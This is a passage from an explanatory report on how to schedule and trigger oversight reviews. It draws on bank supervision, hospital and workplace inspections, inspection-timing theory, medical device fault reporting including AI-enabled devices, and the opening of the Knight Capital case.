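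According to the Federal Reserve's review, supervisors noticed weaknesses in the bank's management of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when the bank failed. In late 2021 they had also issued findings about its ability to meet withdrawals. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating and began to prepare an enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In the review's account, supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus before they acted.

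The bank's assets had roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and the review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how serious its weaknesses had become. But they knew about several of the problems long before the failure, and more frequent examinations would mostly have repeated the same findings.

The interval formula leaves out the time between finding a fault and correcting it. Suppose a fault in the lending program from the earlier examples goes unnoticed for four months on average and then takes the bank a year to fix. Reviewing twice as often cuts its total duration from 16 months to 14, while halving the repair time cuts it to 10. An overseer with a long list of open findings may therefore gain more by enforcing repair deadlines than by reviewing more often.

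### Longer cycles in 2025 and 2026

US supervisors have recently moved towards longer intervals and more discretion. The FDIC has changed how often it examines banks for compliance with consumer protection laws. Its *Examination and Visitation Frequency*, a chapter of its examination manual updated in November 2025, sets the interval by a bank's size and ratings. Well-rated banks with up to $350 million in assets have a full compliance examination every 66 to 78 months. The interval is 54 to 66 months for well-rated banks with up to $3 billion, and 24 to 36 months for larger ones. The FDIC examines poorly rated banks again within two years, or within one year in the worst cases.

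For the two longer cycles, examiners also do a risk analysis at about the mid-point. They follow it with a visit or other action only if there is a clear reason the matter can't wait for the next full examination. The FDIC says it aims to direct its examiners to where the risk of harm to consumers is greatest.

The mid-point analysis matters because without it, the mean detection delay in a 72-month cycle would be about three years. If it relies mainly on complaints and the bank's own data, it may miss silent faults such as unfair refusals of credit. Hirtle and Lopez studied ratings of financial health, and compliance findings may go out of date faster or more slowly, so their results don't show whether five or six years is too long.

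The OCC has kept the 12- or 18-month examination, which the law requires, but has dropped many of the fixed tasks its own policy had added. The change took effect on 1 January 2026 for community banks, which the OCC defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. Under the OCC's *Examinations* (2025), examiners no longer have to assess the risk of lending discrimination in every cycle or test a sample of loans for flood insurance once every three cycles. They decide what to examine based on the bank's size, complexity and risks, and rely more on quarterly off-site monitoring and the bank's own reports. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) said it had also given itself discretion over how often to examine community banks' service to their local areas, including poorer neighbourhoods.

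The OCC argues that most community banks are well run and that fixed tasks distract them from serving customers. An examiner who no longer has to test flood insurance at a bank with few such loans can spend the time on a larger risk. But choosing tasks by risk, like setting triggers, usually requires someone to have thought of the problem first. The OCC also dropped its rule that examiners normally check every quarter on problems they have told a bank to fix, and examiners now check "at appropriate times". Silicon Valley Bank was larger than a community bank and had a different supervisor, but its 31 open findings are a reason to keep fixed dates for follow-up even where examinations become more flexible.

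In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC completed rules that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The following month the three federal banking agencies raised the size limit for the 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion, as a new housing law required. They estimate that up to 188 more banks may qualify (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*).

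The agencies argue in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) that the longer cycle saves time and resources at low-risk banks, and they promise to continue off-site monitoring between visits. The other conditions still apply, so a bank with weak ratings does not qualify. The Federal Reserve can examine a bank sooner if its condition worsens, according to the law firm Sheppard's summary, *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026).

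Some evidence supports the agencies. Eighteen months is six quarters, the lower end of the range that Hirtle and Lopez found for healthy banks. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025) also found that off-site monitoring can change what banks do. After the Central Bank of Brazil's monitoring software flagged a bank, the bank revealed inconsistencies in its risk reports and lent less to weak borrowers. This shows the value of adding alerts, but the US question is how well alerts can make up for less frequent visits.

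The main historical objection comes from the 1980s, when US supervisors also examined banks less often and cut their examination staffs. Lopez writes that some agencies went from one examination a year to one every two years. In a 1997 history of the period, which Hirtle and Lopez cite, the FDIC concluded that the staff cuts had made supervisors less able to find problems early enough to correct them. Supervisors then had to hire more examiners as bank failures rose.

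The savings may also be smaller than they appear. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* found that after the 2006 cut in reporting, the affected publicly traded companies spent about 25% more on internal controls and lost market value relative to similar companies. Shareholders apparently paid for some of the checking that supervisors had stopped doing. The study covered reports rather than visits, so a longer examination cycle may have a different effect.

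Another weakness is that a bank qualifies for the longer cycle partly through its last rating, which goes out of date during the cycle. This may matter little in a calm year, but in the difficult years of 1990 and 1991, a rating was almost useless after six or seven quarters. A bank on an 18-month cycle would therefore have been examined again just as its last examination stopped being informative. Supervisors can shorten the cycle when a crisis begins, but many banks would then need early examinations at the same time, and examiners take years to train.

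## Announced, random and surprise reviews

People who know the date of the next review can prepare for it and relax afterwards. An overseer can announce the date, draw it at random, or arrive without notice. A visit without notice isn't necessarily random. If an inspector always comes in the first week of May, people will expect the visit after a few years.

### Effort timed to the visit

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, used to announce most of its inspections, or surveys. In the late 1990s it fully surveyed each hospital every three years. A study of data from 1995 to 1997, summarised on the Commission's website, found that hospitals complied better with its standards as the survey approached, but that the improvement began to fade once the survey was over. According to Relias Media's *Ding-dong! JCAHO calling*, the Commission decided that from January 2000 it would stop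 giving notice of its extra surveys at randomly chosen hospitals. A critic quoted in Relias Media's *JCAHO’s one concession* objected that hospitals would still hear about the other 95% of surveys weeks or months ahead.

The engineers who maintain the bank's lending program may likewise postpone risky updates and test more carefully in the month before an audit.

Random timing removes the safe period after a visit, but some visits come too soon after the last one to find much, and others come very late. If a review is equally likely on every day and the average interval is *T* years, the mean detection delay is *T* instead of *T*/2, because the expected wait is the same however recent the last review was. In the bank example from the interval formula, this raises the lowest possible yearly cost from 141,000 dollars to 200,000. These figures assume that nobody changes their behaviour because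 of the timing, so better conduct would have to save at least 59,000 dollars a year to make up the difference.

A cheaper compromise is to divide the calendar into equal periods of length *T* and hold one review on a random day in each. The mean delay is 7*T*/12, and the bank's lowest cost is about 153,000. But if each period is a calendar year, engineers reviewed in January know that they won't be reviewed again before the following January.

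Good records can make the choice between announced and surprise reviews matter less. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects each audit firm every year or every three years, depending on the firm's size, and examines a random sample of its past audits. The firm may know when the inspectors will come, but it can't improve work that it finished months ago. A bank's auditor could likewise announce the date and draw files from the whole year. This works only if the records are complete and nobody can alter them, and it doesn't help with things that leave no record, such as the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen.

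### When the inspector wants both effort and information

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz worked out when a regulator should inspect a firm to learn about it and also keep it working hard. In their model, the firm's quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random, λ times a year on average, and after each shock quality is high with a probability equal to the firm's effort. Effort can never reach 1, so even the most diligent firm sometimes has low quality.

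The public learns the firm's quality only through inspections, which cost the regulator money. The firm faces no fines, but its income depends on its reputation, which is the probability the public assigns to its quality being high. An inspection moves the reputation to 1 if quality is high or 0 if it is low. The reputation then gradually returns towards the long-run average as the result gets older.

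Effort today pays off only if quality is still high when the inspector arrives. The firm discounts future income at a rate *r*, and shocks wipe out the effect of today's effort at the rate λ. An inspection *T* years away therefore has its influence on the firm reduced by the factor *e*^(−(*r* + λ)*T*). Varas and colleagues show that the firm keeps up full effort as long as the expected value of this factor never falls below

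*q* = *k*(*r* + λ)/λ,

where *k* is the cost of effort.

Suppose a company sells lending software and depends on its reputation with banks. Shocks arrive once a year on average, the discount rate is 10%, and a full unit of effort costs a fifth of the difference in income between a perfect reputation and a ruined one. Then *q* is 0.22. With fixed dates, the regulator has to inspect at least every 16.5 months. If it inspected only every two years, the company would neglect quality for the first seven and a half months after each visit and then start working.

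With random timing, the regulator can keep the company at full effort by inspecting once every 3.2 years on average. Fixed dates require more than twice as many inspections, because an incentive that is just strong enough right after a visit is stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. A constant chance of inspection keeps the incentive at the required strength every day.

But the regulator may also want the information for its own sake, for example to steer children towards better schools. A second inspection immediately after the first would reveal nothing new, but its value grows as the first result ages, quickly at first and then more slowly. Purely random timing leaves some inspections too close together and others too far apart. In the software example, about 7% of companies would get a second inspection within three months of the first, while 21% would wait more than five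 years. A regulator that cared only about information would do best to inspect at fixed intervals.

For a regulator with both aims, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy can combine the two. Each inspected firm gets a holiday during which nobody visits it. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest into a random draw, where each has the same chance of inspection however long it has waited. The holiday may be longer or shorter depending on the last result. In the software example, the regulator would inspect about 2.6% of the companies in the draw each month. These are some of the combinations that would keep the companies at full effort:

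| Holiday after an inspection | Share inspected when it ends | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.1 years |
| 12 months | 57% | 2.4 years |
| 16.5 months | 100% | 1.4 years |

The six-month inspection holiday rules out the visits from which the regulator would learn least, and requires only about 5% more inspections than a purely random policy. Longer holidays soon require many more inspections.

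The best policy depends on the cost of inspections relative to the value of the information they provide. If inspections are cheap, the regulator will inspect often just to gather information. This gives the firm enough reason to make an effort, so fixed dates are best. Random timing is better if effort is costly to the firm, or if quality changes very quickly, because the firm can then raise quality just before a known date. Varas and colleagues expect moderate fines to favour fixed dates, since fines already discourage neglect.

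They also suggest that fixed dates suit safety inspections, where the inspector needs to find a hazard in time to prevent a disaster. Their example is the regular aircraft checks required by US rules. However, they acknowledge that US workplace safety inspections are often random, and another theory suggests that random timing can be right.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Ball and Knoepfle (2023) studied an inspector who wants only to keep someone working, with as few inspections as possible. According to Achim and Knoepfle's summary in *Relational enforcement* (2024), fixed inspection dates are best when the worker must achieve a breakthrough, and random dates are best when the worker must avoid a breakdown. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals any past neglect, and a worwho fails it loses the project. A breakthrough or breakdown also ends the project, and the result depends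 on how likely the project is to last until the inspector comes.

Suppose a properly run research project has a 50% chance of succeeding each year until it does, and a neglected one never succeeds. A funder can inspect unfinished projects at the end of the second year, or toss a coin to choose between the end of the first year and the end of the third. A neglected project will be unfinished on any of these dates, so if we ignore impatience, both plans deter neglect equally. But the fixed date requires fewer inspections, because a properly run project has a 25% chance of being unfinished after two years, compared with about 31% under the coin toss (the average of 50% and 12.5%).

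Suppose a neglected power plant has an even chance of breaking down each year, and a well-run plant never breaks down. An operator whose plant has already broken down has lost the job and has nothing more to fear from an inspector, so the threat of inspection depends on the chance that a neglected plant lasts until then. That chance is 25% if the inspection comes at two years, and 31% if a coin toss decides between one year and three. The inspector pays for one inspection of a well-run plant either way, so the coin toss is a stronger threat for the same money.

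If a coin toss decides which of two dates an inspection falls on, an operator who isn't visited on the first date knows that nobody will come for two years. A constant chance of inspection avoids this weakness, and it is the cheapest policy for work that prevents breakdowns.

If neglect doesn't change how long a project lasts, fixed and random dates cost the same here. In the model of Varas and colleagues, by contrast, random dates are always cheaper when only effort matters, because the inspector sees only current quality and neglect soon after a visit may leave no trace by the next one. Here the evidence of neglect never disappears, so working harder just before a visit doesn't hide it. If people could quickly erase the evidence by returning to work, random timing would again be better.

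If inspections sometimes miss neglect, that is a reason to space them out, because a second visit soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. Fixed dates are then best even for some work that prevents breakdowns. Where neglect makes breakdowns likely enough, the best policy is again to have a period without inspections, inspect some of those under review when it ends, and inspect the rest at random.

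The two theories seem to disagree about safety because they make different assumptions about why the inspector comes. Varas and colleagues assume that the inspector can find a hazard and get it fixed, and that the operator already wants to avoid accidents. In the breakdown model, the threat of inspection keeps everyone working, so the inspector only confirms that they are working and learns nothing useful. Fixed dates suit hazards like metal fatigue in an aircraft wing, which no one chooses and a conscientious mechanic can miss, while random visits suit hazards that workers create, such as by removing a safety guard to speed up a machine.

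The bank's lending program may become inaccurate because the applicants have changed, which involves no neglect, or because engineers skipped a test. The bank could audit the program's accuracy on fixed dates and check at random whether engineers have tested their updates.

### Inspecting firms that report on themselves

Both theories assume that the inspector will carry out a random plan faithfully, which is hard to rely on. Inspections cost money, and an inspector who expects a firm to comply will be tempted to skip one. A firm notices if nobody comes on a fixed date, but when dates are random, it can't tell whether the inspector skipped a visit or the plan didn't call for one.

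Achim and Knoepfle study an inspector who can't make a binding promise, and a firm that knows whether it complies and reports this to the inspector, who can fine it up to a limit. They show that periodic inspections can keep the firm honest and working as hard as it can, and that the inspector gains nothing from random timing in this case. Skipping an inspection would save money that day, but the firm would conclude that it was no longer being watched and would stop making an effort.

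As long as the firm reports that it complies, it pays no fines and the inspector visits at regular intervals. If the firm reports a breach, inspections stop and it pays a continuing fine until it reports that it complies again. The interval before the next inspection then restarts. The inspector saves money by not visiting a firm that has confessed, and the fine removes any reason to confess falsely. If an inspection reveals that the firm has lied, the firm pays the largest possible penalty.

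The firm might still be tempted to hide a breach and try to fix it before the next inspection. To prevent this, it also pays a one-off fine when it reports the breach. The fine rises with the time since the last inspection or breach, so a firm that delays its report pays more. Achim and Knoepfle point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency also reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

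An inspector who could commit to random visits would need fewer of them. Suppose shocks arrive once a year, a firm at full effort complies after nine shocks out of ten, and the discount rate is 10%. If the largest penalty is worth 30 times the yearly cost of full effort, Achim and Knoepfle's formulas give a fixed interval of 2.4 years. Random visits would deter the firm just as well with an average of one visit every 14.5 years while the firm complies. The gap depends on the penalty and the other assumptions, but in their model the random policy is always cheaper.

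They suggest two ways to make such a commitment believable. One is to have one party plan inspections and another carry them out, as in German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, conducts them. The planner then saves no inspection costs by skipping an audit. The other is for an inspector with many firms to visit a fixed share of them each year and publish the results, so that anyone can count the visits. A bank could use the first method by having its audit committee draw the dates and a separate team conduct the reviews.

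Commitment matters more when compliance changes quickly. As shocks become more frequent, the cost of keeping a firm honest with predictable inspections eventually grows without limit, while the cost with random inspections falls. A program that engineers update every week may be close to this situation. Self-reporting also fails, whatever the timing of inspections, when a firm doesn't know it has a problem. The firm in the model always knows whether it complies, but a bank may not notice a fault in its lending program.

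### Hospitals during survey week

By 2008 the Joint Commission's full surveys were unannounced. They take place every 18 to 36 months, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Once the surveyors arrive, everyone in the hospital can know they are there. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) used this in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* to test whether patients do better while surveyors are watching.

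The study covered admissions of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared about 245,000 admissions during survey weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals didn't choose the survey week, and patients in the two groups had similar characteristics and reasons for admission.

| Deaths within 30 days of admission | Survey weeks | Other weeks | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
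|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points (−0.22 to −0.01) |
| Major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points (−0.74 to −0.03) |

The overall difference amounts to roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in survey weeks, with a confidence interval from about 25 to 540. As a check, Barnett and colleagues shuffled the survey dates 1,000 times, and the real difference was larger than 99.5% of the differences produced by the shuffled dates.

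It's unclear what the hospitals did differently. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, and neither did the other outcomes the researchers measured, including a common hospital infection and deaths after cardiac arrest. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Jena suggested that closer attention during the survey might affect doctors' decisions. AcademyHealth, a US organisation for health research, cautioned that the study was observational and did not prove a causal link, although the unpredictable survey dates make one more likely.

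The fall in mortality was temporary. If the threat of a surprise visit had already kept hospitals at their best, mortality would not have fallen when the surveyors arrived. Either the threat was too weak, or staff can't keep up that level of attention for months. The timing of the surveys may be part of the reason. Hospitals can expect no visit for 18 months after each survey, and if the dates are spread evenly over the next 18 months, the chance of a visit in the coming month rises from about 6% at the start to near certainty at the end.

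A surprise visit also doesn't ensure that the inspector sees normal conditions. In Fox News' *When hospital inspectors are in town, fewer patients die, study says*, Barnett said that survey week measures "the capacity of the hospital to mobilize the troops" and not its quality. A reviewer who sits beside the bank's loan officers for a week may not see their normal work either, a problem that reviewing files from earlier months avoids.

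The study cannot show whether unannounced surveys are better than announced ones, because it covered only unannounced ones. The older finding that hospitals prepared for announced surveys doesn't settle the question, since it concerned compliance with standards, not deaths. Months of preparation for a known date might save more lives than one week of extra care during an unannounced survey. To compare the two policies, researchers would have to measure mortality over the whole period between surveys.

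### Randomly chosen workplaces in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries than expected from the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no evidence of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

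In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained why the study measured injuries with workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find that a firm's log is incomplete and order it to keep better records, so an inspection can make injuries appear to rise. The same problem could arise at the bank, where an audit that improves complaint handling may be followed by more recorded complaints even though the program has improved.

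The study falls short of a randomised controlled trial, although Levine described it as one. The US Department of Labor's review noted that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew firms. They built the comparison group by matching each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited, so the comparison group may include firms that the regulator drew but never inspected. The Department rated the causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

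The study provides good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but much less evidence about when to inspect. Varas and colleagues cite it as a sign that random inspections give firms an important incentive. However, the regulator could also have chosen the firms in the comparison group, so any effect that the threat of inspection had on both groups cancels out. Levine acknowledged that the method does not measure how this threat affects other workplaces. The study estimates the effect of receiving a visit, and a visit on a date announced a year earlier might have reduced injuries as much.

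The effect lasted at least five years, the longest period studied, whereas the improvement in hospitals was temporary. Levine suggests that inspected firms may have fixed violations, learned from the inspector or become more aware of safety. Repairs would explain the difference best, since a new machine guard stays in place after the inspector leaves, while extra attention may fade. If this is right, the timing of a visit matters more when safety depends on people's daily care than when the reviewer can order lasting corrections.

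A regulator could directly test the effect of announcing inspection dates. It could give notice to a randomly selected half of its sites, inspect all sites equally often, and compare injuries in the two groups over the whole time between visits.

Random selection also helps overseers find out whether their reviews work. About half of US workplace safety inspections follow complaints or accidents. Levine points out that firms with a sudden rise in injuries usually improve soon afterwards anyway. An overseer who reviews only after something has gone wrong could therefore see improvement after most reviews even if the reviews did nothing.

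## How an exception becomes a review

A scheduled review starts because its date has come, but a triggered review depends on what several people have already done. Someone has to notice the fault and report it. Someone else has to see that the report matters and pass it to a person who can order a review. After the review, the organisation still has to fix the fault and check that the fix worked. For the wrongful refusals at the bank, the chain might look like this:

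| Step | Who owns it at the bank | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Event: the program refuses good applicants | The engineers who maintain the program | The program keeps no record of its reasons |
| Detection | The analysts who watch approval rates, or branch staff | Each refusal looks normal by itself |
| Report | Whoever noticed the problem | They think it doesn't count, or don't know whom to tell |
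| Triage (sorting reports by urgency) | The complaints team | The report waits behind hundreds of false alarms |
| Escalation | The head of the complaints team | She can't pause the program and doesn't call anyone who can |
| Review | The risk department | Reviewers explain one refusal and don't look for others |
| Action | The engineers, with a manager's approval | The repair is too narrow, or causes a new fault |
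| Closure | The risk department | Nobody checks that the repair worked |

If each of the seven steps after the event works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the bank resolves only 48% of its faults. If one of the steps works only half the time, the share falls to 27%. Improving that step to nine times out of ten brings the share back to 48%, while making one of the other steps perfect raises it only to 30%. It therefore makes sense to find the weakest step before improving any of them.

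### Five kinds of trigger

An *incident* is harm, or a near miss, that has already happened. Few people will dispute that it deserves a review, but the review often comes after the damage. A *complaint* can come earlier and needs no proof. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a medical device on the market is deficient in quality, safety or performance. The manufacturer has to evaluate each complaint to decide whether the law requires a report. But people complain only if they know that something has gone wrong, and the refused loan applicants did not know.

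A *crossed threshold*, such as a jump in the refusal rate, can trigger a review even if no one feels wronged. But someone has to choose which number to watch and decide who must act when it passes the limit.

A *major change*, such as a new version of the program or its use on a new group of customers, can start a review before the program harms anyone. But the people making the change often decide whether it is major, and a review would delay their work.

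*Whistleblowing* matters most when the people in charge know about a problem and are hiding it, so whistleblowers need a way to report that bypasses those people. The FDA's new reporting platform accepts whistleblower reports alongside consumer complaints and reports of harm, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

### When most alarms are false

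Suppose an automated system makes a million decisions a month, and 100 of them are faulty. An alarm flags 90% of the faulty decisions and 1% of the sound ones. Because 999,900 decisions are sound, the alarm produces about 10,000 false alerts along with 90 true ones, so only about one alert in 112 is true. If staff have time to check 500 alerts and choose them at random, they will find four or five faults on average.

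The alarm is still useful. Without it, 500 random checks a month would find a fault about once every 20 months. But the staff's time limits the number of faults they find, so an alarm that flagged more of the faults would hardly help. A stricter alarm that flags only 60% of faulty decisions, but just 0.1% of sound ones, would let the staff find about 28 faults a month.

Another option is a second filter that uses information the first alarm lacks, such as the applicant's bank statements. Suppose the filter passes 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

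| What staff choose from | Faulty decisions | Sound decisions | Faults found in 500 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.05 |
| All alerts | 90 | 9,999 | 4.5 |
| Alerts from a stricter alarm | 60 | 1,000 | 28 |
| Alerts that pass the second filter | 81 | 500 | 70 |

With the filter, reviewers find about 16 times as many faults for the same work, though it discards nine true alerts. This is a small loss if the nine are a random selection, but designers often build a filter from past cases, so it may reject new kinds of faults.

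If all nine are faults of one new kind, staff who checked unfiltered alerts at random would find one about every two months. With the filter, they would never see one. If they set aside 50 of the 500 checks for rejected alerts, they would still find one only about every 21 months, because the nine are among about 9,500 rejected alerts. A complaint or a whistleblower may well reveal the new kind of fault sooner.

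Finding only four or five faults may also be enough if they share a cause. If one bad update caused all 90 flagged faults, 500 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Staff could then search for every decision the update affected. This works only if the reviewer asks what else the same cause may have damaged, instead of correcting one decision and closing the file. Reviewers who see a hundred false alerts for each true one may also stop looking carefully.

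### Who must report a faulty medical device

Medical devices show how such a chain works on a large scale. US law gives manufacturers, importers and hospitals separate duties to report faults, and the FDA publishes the reports, which lets researchers study what reaches the regulator and when. These are the main deadlines:

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
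|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, and others the FDA designates | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
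| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

A malfunction counts as dangerous if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions but may do so voluntarily. The rules for facilities also don't cover doctors' offices.

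The deadlines start when the reporter becomes aware of an event, so a company that is slow to notice a problem does not miss them. When a device seriously injures a patient in hospital, the hospital has about two weeks to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to tell the FDA. The FDA may therefore not hear of the injury for about six weeks, even if both report on time.

### Reports that arrive late or never

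Many incidents are never reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (2026) combined surveys of health professionals about harm involving medical devices. About 45% of respondents had encountered such an event, but about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied widely between surveys, and the two figures come from partly different sets of studies, so they give only a rough idea of how much goes unreported.

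Evidence on hospital harm of all kinds, not just harm from devices, supports the same conclusion. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that hospitals' incident reports and other monitoring systems were missing half of the harm events that the office had already identified among Medicare patients. Staff often had not regarded the event as harm, or said that they didn't normally record such events, in many cases because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record, and made improvements after even fewer.

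Hospitals also failed to report some recorded events to outside bodies. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, identified 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and they reported five. The numbers are small, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

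Manufacturers' reports often reach the FDA late. Researchers examined 4.4 million reports that the agency received between September 2019 and December 2022, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. Manufacturers sent 71% within 30 days of learning of the event, 4.5% between one and six months after, and 9.1%, or about 403,000 reports, more than six months after. The remaining 15% had missing or invalid dates. The announcement's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports appears to include these, though some may have been on time. Without them, about 600,000 reports were late, or 16% of those with usable dates.

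The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Reports on high-risk devices were late more often than reports on low-risk ones (22.4% compared with 6.9%). Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that the FDA could reduce the problem considerably by pressing a few companies. The study could not show why reports were late or whether the delays injured anyone. It also relied on the manufacturers' own dates, and a company that reports late may misstate when it learned of an event.

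In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for reports on the products it regulates, and planned to add medical devices by the end of May. The system publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, so outsiders can notice a pattern sooner. But as Morgan Lewis points out, it doesn't change what companies have to report. If a manufacturer sends a report six months late, the public will still see it late.

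### From report to closure

FDA officials say they receive and review between two and four million reports on devices a year, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. If each report took ten minutes to read, three million would occupy about 250 people full-time. The agency therefore has a triage problem much like the one in the alarm example.

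The strongest action that usually follows is a recall, in which the manufacturer removes a device from use or corrects it. The FDA oversaw 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem first in 96% of them, and the FDA did in nearly all the rest. The agency can order a recall but has not done so since 1992. The process therefore depends heavily on companies that lose money when they escalate a problem. But manufacturers also see complaints first and have an interest in fixing a dangerous product before the regulator steps in, so the 96% figure doesn't prove that the FDA's own review of reports is weak.

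An inspection can find problems that a company has failed to report. In 2023 an FDA investigator visited the manufacturer of a warming blanket for patients with hypothermia and found that some of the blankets had overheated and burned people's skin. The company had not reported the burns and had no proper procedure for doing so. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December, at least a year after the visit.

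Sometimes the first action doesn't solve the problem. In 2022 the FDA warned health-care providers about reports that a silicone breathing tube could block patients' airways. Two days later the manufacturer sent customers advice on what to do if this happened. In July 2024 the manufacturer told them to stop using the tubes and remove them. By then it had received 77 complaints, dating from March 2020 to May 2024, about problems ranging from poor breathing to brain injury and death.

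The FDA can check whether a recall has worked by reading the manufacturer's progress reports and by checking whether hospitals received the recall notice and followed it. Officials told GAO that they often skip both tasks because they lack staff and prioritize the most serious recalls and the early steps. They described the last step, formally ending a recall, as on the "back burner". The FDA aims to end a recall within three months of the manufacturer completing it, but took more than 90 working days, or over four months, for 74% of the recalls it ended. The average for the most serious class was 263 working days, or about a year.

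Some of this delay is only in the paperwork, because the manufacturer may have repaired every device long before the recall closes. Even so, a trade association told GAO that an open recall can lead patients to choose a less helpful treatment. The missing checks are more worrying, because if nobody asks hospitals whether they received the notice, the devices under an open recall may have been repaired or may still be injuring people.

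### Reports on AI-enabled devices

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found adverse-event reports for only 36 (5.2%) of 691 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The 489 reports included 30 injuries and one death.

Manufacturers recalled a larger share of the devices with reports (14 of 36, or 39%) than of those without (26 of 655, or 4%). But 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no reports, so an overseer who waited for reports before looking at a device would have missed those 26.

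Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched more widely, looking up 903 devices in the FDA's database and in safety notices from 18 European countries. Of these, 826 appeared in neither source, but manufacturers had recalled 22 of them, about half of the 43 recalls in the study. Manufacturers recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources. Some association between safety notices and recalls is expected, because a European safety notice announces a corrective action and so may describe the same event as the recall. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after the FDA had authorised the device.

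Both studies had to match devices to reports through reference numbers or names, so they may have missed some reports. Even with perfect matching, a device without reports could be safe, rarely used, or faulty in a way that nobody notices. According to *From model failure to system harm*, reports show that AI-enabled devices can contribute to harm but don't give a reliable estimate of how often they do.

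The reports that exist cover few products and often omit basic details. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to 823 AI-enabled devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Two reports were filed as deaths, but both deaths were apparently unrelated to the device. Counting reports would have made a platform for monitoring patients' heart rates look like one of the safer products, because it had only two, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

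The form's basic assumption, that a fault happens to one patient at a time, is harder to fix than missing details. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong about the group, but a doctor whose patient turns out to be healthy can't call the prediction a malfunction, because the program gave a 20% chance of that result. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares many predictions with outcomes, and no single event obliges anyone to do that. Doctors may also ignore a program they find useless and not tell the manufacturer.

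Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to a device's training data or the conditions in which hospitals use it, and also check how well it performs for different groups of patients. This would add a routine review to a system in which most reviews begin only after harm occurs. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that the patient population can change without the manufacturer knowing, so a report on changes alone would be less useful.

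### Knight Capital's unread emails

On 1 August 2012 a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes cost the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the failure in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

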